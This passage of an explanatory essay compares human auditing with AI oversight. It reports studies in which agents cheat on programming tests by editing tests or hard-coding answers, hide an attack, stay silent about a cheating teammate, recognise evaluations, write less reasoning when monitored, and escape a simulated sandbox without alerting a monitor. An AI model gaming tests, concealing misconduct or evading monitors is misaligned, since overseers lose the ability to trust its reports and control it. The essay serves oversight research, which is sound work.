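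An auditor can do better by checking the reasoning or running a test, as Gemini 3 Flash did with puzzles it could rarely solve. All of this evidence also concerns wrong answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether two models tend to overlook the same hidden backdoor. A developer would have to plant some backdoors to find out.

### Penalties

A manager who falsifies accounts risks prison, and that presumably prevents many frauds that no auditor would have caught. The closest equivalent for a model is that its developer may retrain it or shut it down. This would deter a model only if it expected to be caught and cared about the consequences.

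Ozer and colleagues provide a little evidence. They gave each agent a programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies leap years, while the fifth test wrongly treated 1900 as one. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, which meant editing the test or hard-coding the expected answer. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth that the researchers controlled, and all four shared a chat. The researchers told half of the 420 teams that a human auditor would review the chat.

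About 59% of agents cheated in the teams that expected an auditor, compared with 64% in the others. Ozer and colleagues had not set out to test this difference. The warning also covered the chat rather than the code, and mentioned no penalty. It seemed to increase one kind of rule-breaking, since 6.3% of the warned agents discussed their own task in the chat, compared with 3.2% of the rest. In most of these messages the agents pointed out the faulty test, and they addressed some to "the team lead", so they may have been trying to reach whoever was reading.

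The Hugging Face attack is more worrying because the agents expected a check and a penalty, and worked hard to hide what they were doing. METR also found that some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Threatening to fail an agent will do little to deter it if it accepts failure for the sake of the group.

### Models that report other models

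Employees expose more corporate frauds than auditors do, and they often lose their jobs as a result. A model has no job to lose if it reports other models, and it might encounter misconduct by them that no auditor would think to look for.

In a third of the teams in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the fourth agent confessed in the chat, "I just hardcoded the expected value so all tests pass", and added that everyone did the same. About 30% of the other agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user, and telling them about the auditor made little difference (31% against 29%).

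Reporting rates varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported their teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, while the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. The two Claude models made about 108 of the 126 reports, although they were only two-sevenths of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported nobody because it never opened the message.

The two Claude models also never cheated, while the other five cheated in at least 77% of cases after reading or ignoring the confession. The models most willing to report a teammate were therefore the ones that least needed monitoring. A developer that runs many copies of one untrustworthy model cannot count on any of them to report the rest. A mixed team might need only one honest member, if the others let it see what they are doing. In this study, the cheating agent confessed to the whole team, which a model with something serious to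 hide would avoid. The study also did not measure how often agents accuse an innocent teammate.

Agents were also somewhat influenced by another agent's example. When the fourth agent instead announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate fell from 78% to 45%. After the confession, the rate rose to 98%, and one agent justified its own cheating to the user as "the team's established practice". Professional standards, both good and bad, presumably spread among people in a similar way.

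### Courts and rivals

A court can punish witnesses who lie and compel a company to produce documents. A developer needs no court order to read its own models' records, so in that respect it has more power over a model than a court has over a company. But the developer is also an interested party, since it owns both the auditor and the model under audit and decides what to do about the findings. Outsiders without legal powers depend on its goodwill. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days by invitation. The company shared more than a thousand transcripts but could redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

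Competitors, journalists and investors who bet against a company can all gain by exposing its faults. Debate is meant to give two models the same incentive to expose each other. Another option is to use a rival developer's model as the auditor. The rival company would have a motive to find faults, but its model might not, and the model would still make many of the same errors as the one it audits.

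### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's software had to infer from the steering wheel and the air pressure that a car was in a laboratory, whereas a language model can read its instructions and consider whether they look like a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of test runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

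A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, just as many people behave no differently when they know they are being inspected. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's attempt to distinguish suspecting a test from acting on that suspicion by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a real choice. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

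Without that, good results are hard to interpret. Newer Claude models made far fewer attacks than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test. Bad results are more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model dismisses the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

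An auditor that reads records of ordinary use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but a model may also behave differently when it expects a monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told a monitor was watching. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least secure version, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.) The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,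 the technical report behind these findings, that some of the weakening has come faster than they expected.

### The size of the gap

A layperson and a surgeon differ mainly in training, and many laypeople could have become surgeons with enough years of study. Even the widest gaps in the human cases, such as when people with no programming experience judge code, are between people with the same kind of brain. The gap between two AI models may be smaller than that or much larger.

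An AI auditor may well be closer in knowledge to the model it audits than a human overseer is to an expert. A developer's last two models probably learned from much of the same text, so the older one may know most of the facts that the newer one does. The developer also chooses the auditor and can measure the gap between the two models. It could test a series of auditors of decreasing ability on the same planted flaws to see where detection starts to fail. No regulator can do this with its inspectors.

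The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine depends on each new model being only a small step beyond the last, but developers do not fully control how large each step is. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. The best model it had tested before GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. An auditor that relied on reading a model's working could not have seen how GPT-6 Astra solved them.
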